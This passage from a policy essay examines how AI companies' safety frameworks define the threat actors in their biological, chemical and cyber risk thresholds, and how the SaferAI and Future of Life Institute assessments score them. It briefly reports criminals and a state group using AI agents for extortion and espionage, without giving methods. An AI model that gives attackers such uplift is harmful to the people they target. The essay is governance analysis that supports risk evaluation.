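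Exact wording would also help testers decide whom to recruit or imitate. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write threat scenarios that specify the actor, the weaknesses they exploit, their techniques, the stages of the attack and its likely impact. It says companies should also state which tools, skills and resources the attacker needs. Yet the Forum's report reproduces six members' cyber thresholds, and only Amazon's and Microsoft's mention an attacker. The Forum still describes a consensus on "non-expert uplift" for cyberattacks, and says almost all the thresholds concern help for people with limited training. It based the report on discussions among its members, so the companies may have such people in mind without writing them into their thresholds.

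The third benefit is that a company can't quietly redefine the actor after seeing its results. For example, a threshold might refer to "non-experts", and a trial might find that the model raises the success rate by 25 percentage points among science graduates and by 3 points among people who left school at sixteen. A company that hasn't defined "non-expert" could then decide that graduates are experts and report only the 3 points. Medical researchers often prevent this kind of choice by registering their main outcome before a trial begins.

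Companies can still change an exact definition. Stelling and colleagues report that Anthropic changed its description of the insiders its security had to withstand one week before releasing Claude Opus 4, a model that needed that level of security. They consider the change a weakening and criticize Anthropic for not justifying it. Outsiders could notice the change because the earlier wording was specific, whereas a company that had promised only to keep out "malicious actors" could have aimed for weaker security without changing its text.

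A company can also keep its description of the actor but make the rest of the threshold less precise. Between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind replaced a CBRN passage about "dual-use scientific protocols" with one about "uplift in reference scenarios". It also merged two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one. Stelling and colleagues lowered the framework's scores for this loss of precision, which an exact description of the actor would not have prevented.

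### Arguments for leaving the actor vague

Meta withholds the details of its threat scenarios because it wants to "balance transparency and security". That is a good reason not to publish which step in making a toxin usually defeats beginners, but a poor reason to leave "moderate skill" undefined, since terrorists already know what training they have. Results broken down by skill could help them more by showing whom to recruit, but a company can define its actors without publishing those results. Even Stelling and colleagues, who want companies to publish their risk models, would let them remove dangerous details.

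Another objection is that education poorly predicts what someone can do, and AI is making it a worse predictor. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in one month in early 2025. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Jackson and colleagues conclude that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out a sophisticated attack.

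If the model does nearly all the work, a threshold about someone with "undergraduate level understanding" may describe the least important part of the attack. This is a strong reason to add thresholds based on what a model can do alone, as OpenAI has for cyberattacks, but a weaker reason to be vague about the person in thresholds that still include one. Human skill will probably matter for longer with biological weapons, because they usually require somebody to handle the materials.

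Companies could also define skill by a short test instead of a qualification. A moderately skilled hacker might be someone who can solve beginner exercises without AI but not intermediate ones. That definition would include self-taught criminals at that level and exclude computer science graduates who have forgotten what they learned.

Microsoft objects that the science of evaluation is young, so qualitative thresholds give it "important flexibility". The Frontier Model Forum agrees that the science is young, and says it is still unclear what combination of evidence would show that a model has crossed a cyber threshold. Stelling and colleagues also cite Holden Karnofsky's argument, in an essay on version 3 of Anthropic's policy, that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. For example, a company that had promised a trial with chemistry students might spend its budget on that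 trial even after learning that small teams of laboratory technicians were a bigger danger.

That would be a real drawback, but the company could avoid it by publishing a new definition and explaining the change. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with publishing extensive reasons for a much larger change, when it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Companies can therefore define the actor and still keep their flexibility.

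Exact descriptions also go out of date, as vague ones do, though it is easier to tell when an exact one has. The Frontier Model Forum recommends regularly updating threat models, including their main assumptions, because attackers keep finding new uses for AI. A student who learns hacking from an AI tutor, for example, may become more skilled than one who took the same course in 2023. A fixed baseline only partly solves this, because testers can take away a volunteer's newer tools but not the skills she gained from them. Exact definitions therefore need a date and regular review.

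The most serious danger of an exact description is that it leaves somebody out. For example, Gupta and colleagues' definition of a non-expert excludes chemistry graduates from the chemical group. A company can reduce this danger by keeping a general phrase and adding an example that it promises to count, such as "people of low or moderate skill, including chemistry graduates". Readers would then agree that chemistry graduates count, and the general phrase would still cover people the company hadn't thought of. Amazon's cyber threshold already comes close to this.

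### Counting several actors at once

Choosing one actor for a threshold may be a mistake. Jackson and colleagues propose assessing cyber risk with Bayesian networks, which link variables by their probabilities and update the estimates as evidence arrives. They list the threat actor among the threshold elements that analysts could break down into variables, which would let analysts estimate the risk from several kinds of attacker together.

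This simplified example, with invented figures, covers 1,000 attempted attacks in a year:

| Attackers | Attempts | Success without the model | Success with the model | Extra successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 900 | 0% | 1% | 9 |
| Moderately skilled | 90 | 2% | 12% | 9 |
| Experts | 10 | 40% | 50% | 1 |

The expected number of successful attacks rises from 5.8 to 24.8. If "meaningful uplift" meant 10 percentage points, the model would reach a threshold written for moderately skilled people or for experts, but not one written for beginners. Yet beginners account for nine of the 19 extra attacks, and experts for only one. The Frontier Model Forum calls it an open question how to compare a little help for many novices with help that lets one actor carry out a very large attack. The table doesn't resolve this because it shows the number of attacks but not their size.

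This approach requires more exact descriptions of the actors. If one analyst counts self-taught programmers as beginners and another counts them as moderately skilled, they will put different numbers in the first two rows. Analysts also have to estimate how many people in each group will try. Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their case study, and there is plenty of evidence about it, but there is very little about attempts to make biological weapons. Where data is scarce, they suggest using expert opinion, weighted by each expert's confidence. For biological weapons, the result might be mostly expert opinion.

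### What the independent assessments measure

The two most detailed independent assessments of safety frameworks don't score how exactly a company describes its threat actors.

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. One researcher first scored the risk governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. They considered only what the frameworks promised, not the companies' model reports or whether the promises were any good. They scored 2025 versions of the frameworks, such as Anthropic's version 2.2, so the results predate most of the 2026 rewrites.

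How a company described threat actors had little effect on its risk modeling score. The criteria cover whether a company has published step-by-step accounts of how harm could happen, whether it has a clear method, and whether outsiders have checked its work. Meta scored highest, at 41%. xAI came second, at 31%, largely because it listed five steps toward a biological or chemical weapon. At the time, xAI described the people taking those steps only as "bad actors" or "a malicious actor". Microsoft, which has the clearest description of an individual expert, scored 5%.

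The criterion for qualitative thresholds is whether they are "precise enough to provide a clear signal" about risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each scored 50%, while Microsoft and Amazon each scored 25%. Stelling and colleagues suggested, among other things, that Amazon separate its CBRN threshold by type of weapon. There they dropped the "non-" from Amazon's phrase, so the threshold appears to be about "a subject matter expert". This was surely a slip, since they quote the phrase correctly elsewhere, and it doesn't affect their criticism.

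The criterion that comes closest to addressing threat actors accounts for only 1.5% of the total score. It measures whether a company gives reasons to believe its testers try as hard to draw out a model's abilities as real attackers would. OpenAI scored 90%, and Anthropic and Microsoft 75%. Magic scored zero, even though its framework describes an undergraduate hacker with three months and $1 million.

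Stelling and colleagues say in their glossary that a threat scenario should specify the type of actor, including skill level, and in their comments on Amazon's safeguards they ask the company to define "malicious" more precisely. But a company could rewrite all its descriptions of actors with little change in its score.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a similar gap. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators within an area, and the institute averaged the grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

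None of the index's 37 indicators concerns the wording frameworks use to describe threat actors. The four indicators on safety frameworks come from SaferAI, so the index isn't an independent check on what Stelling and colleagues left out. It also doesn't cover Microsoft or Amazon, the two companies that rely most on levels of education to describe threat actors. The index's reviewers credited xAI with some useful threat modeling, but they read the August 2025 framework, and xAI has since removed the five steps.

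The Future of Life Institute reports that thresholds are rarely quantitative, so the public can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Naming a biology graduate as the actor wouldn't solve this unless the company also specified how much the graduate had to improve. The institute also reports that none of the nine companies ran human uplift trials on the flagship models its index assessed, so a more exact definition of the actor couldn't have improved the choice of volunteers.

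### Decisions that turned on something else

If actor wording mattered a great deal in practice, it should have decided at least some of the recent classifications. These five, all from 2026, are the best documented:

| Case | Company's conclusion | Main basis | Would a more exact actor have changed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse Spark, chemical and biological | High before safeguards | Written tasks; Meta couldn't rule out every scenario | Probably not |
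| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, cyber | High, as a precaution | 97% on hacking exercises | Probably not |
| OpenAI's Astra, cyber | Critical | What the model could do without human help | No |
| xAI's Grok 4.5, biology and chemistry | "sub-threshold" | Tests of the model | Unclear, because xAI published no threshold |
| The unnamed model in Gupta and colleagues' study, CBRN | Below the threshold "overall" | Plans written by 527 participants | Possibly |

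Meta and OpenAI didn't have to settle who the actor was. Meta adopts the higher rating when it can't rule out a risk, which may even make vague wording safer. If a company has to rule out danger under every reasonable meaning of "moderate skill", it is more likely to adopt the higher rating when the term is vague. But no framework requires companies to consider every meaning, so a company could pick the most convenient one.

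xAI did mention an actor, but only in its conclusion. Defining "already-trained" would make that conclusion easier to judge, but without a published threshold, readers still couldn't tell how close the model was to a limit.

The study by Gupta and colleagues is the most likely case of a decision that depended on the actor, because its definition of the actor determined who took part. Chemistry graduates might have written better plans with the model's help than the recruited participants did. But their plans would have had to be much better to meet the study's standard for "reliably" delivering a weapon, because experts rated the participants' chemical plans far below it. The radiological plans met every condition, so the model was below the threshold only because of the word "overall", which does not describe the actor.

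Wording could still matter despite these cases. Companies are more likely to publicize a high rating than to disclose that a narrow reading of an actor phrase kept a model just below a threshold. A narrow reading is also hard to detect if the company doesn't describe its volunteers, as in Amazon's report on Nova 2.0 Lite.

Exact wording matters most when a model can help some people who could be called "non-experts" but not others. Suppose a company's models become good enough to guide science graduates in January and complete beginners in October. The definition of "non-expert" would matter only between those months, when it would decide whether new models need extra safeguards. If the company publishes a model's weights during that time, it can't add the safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.
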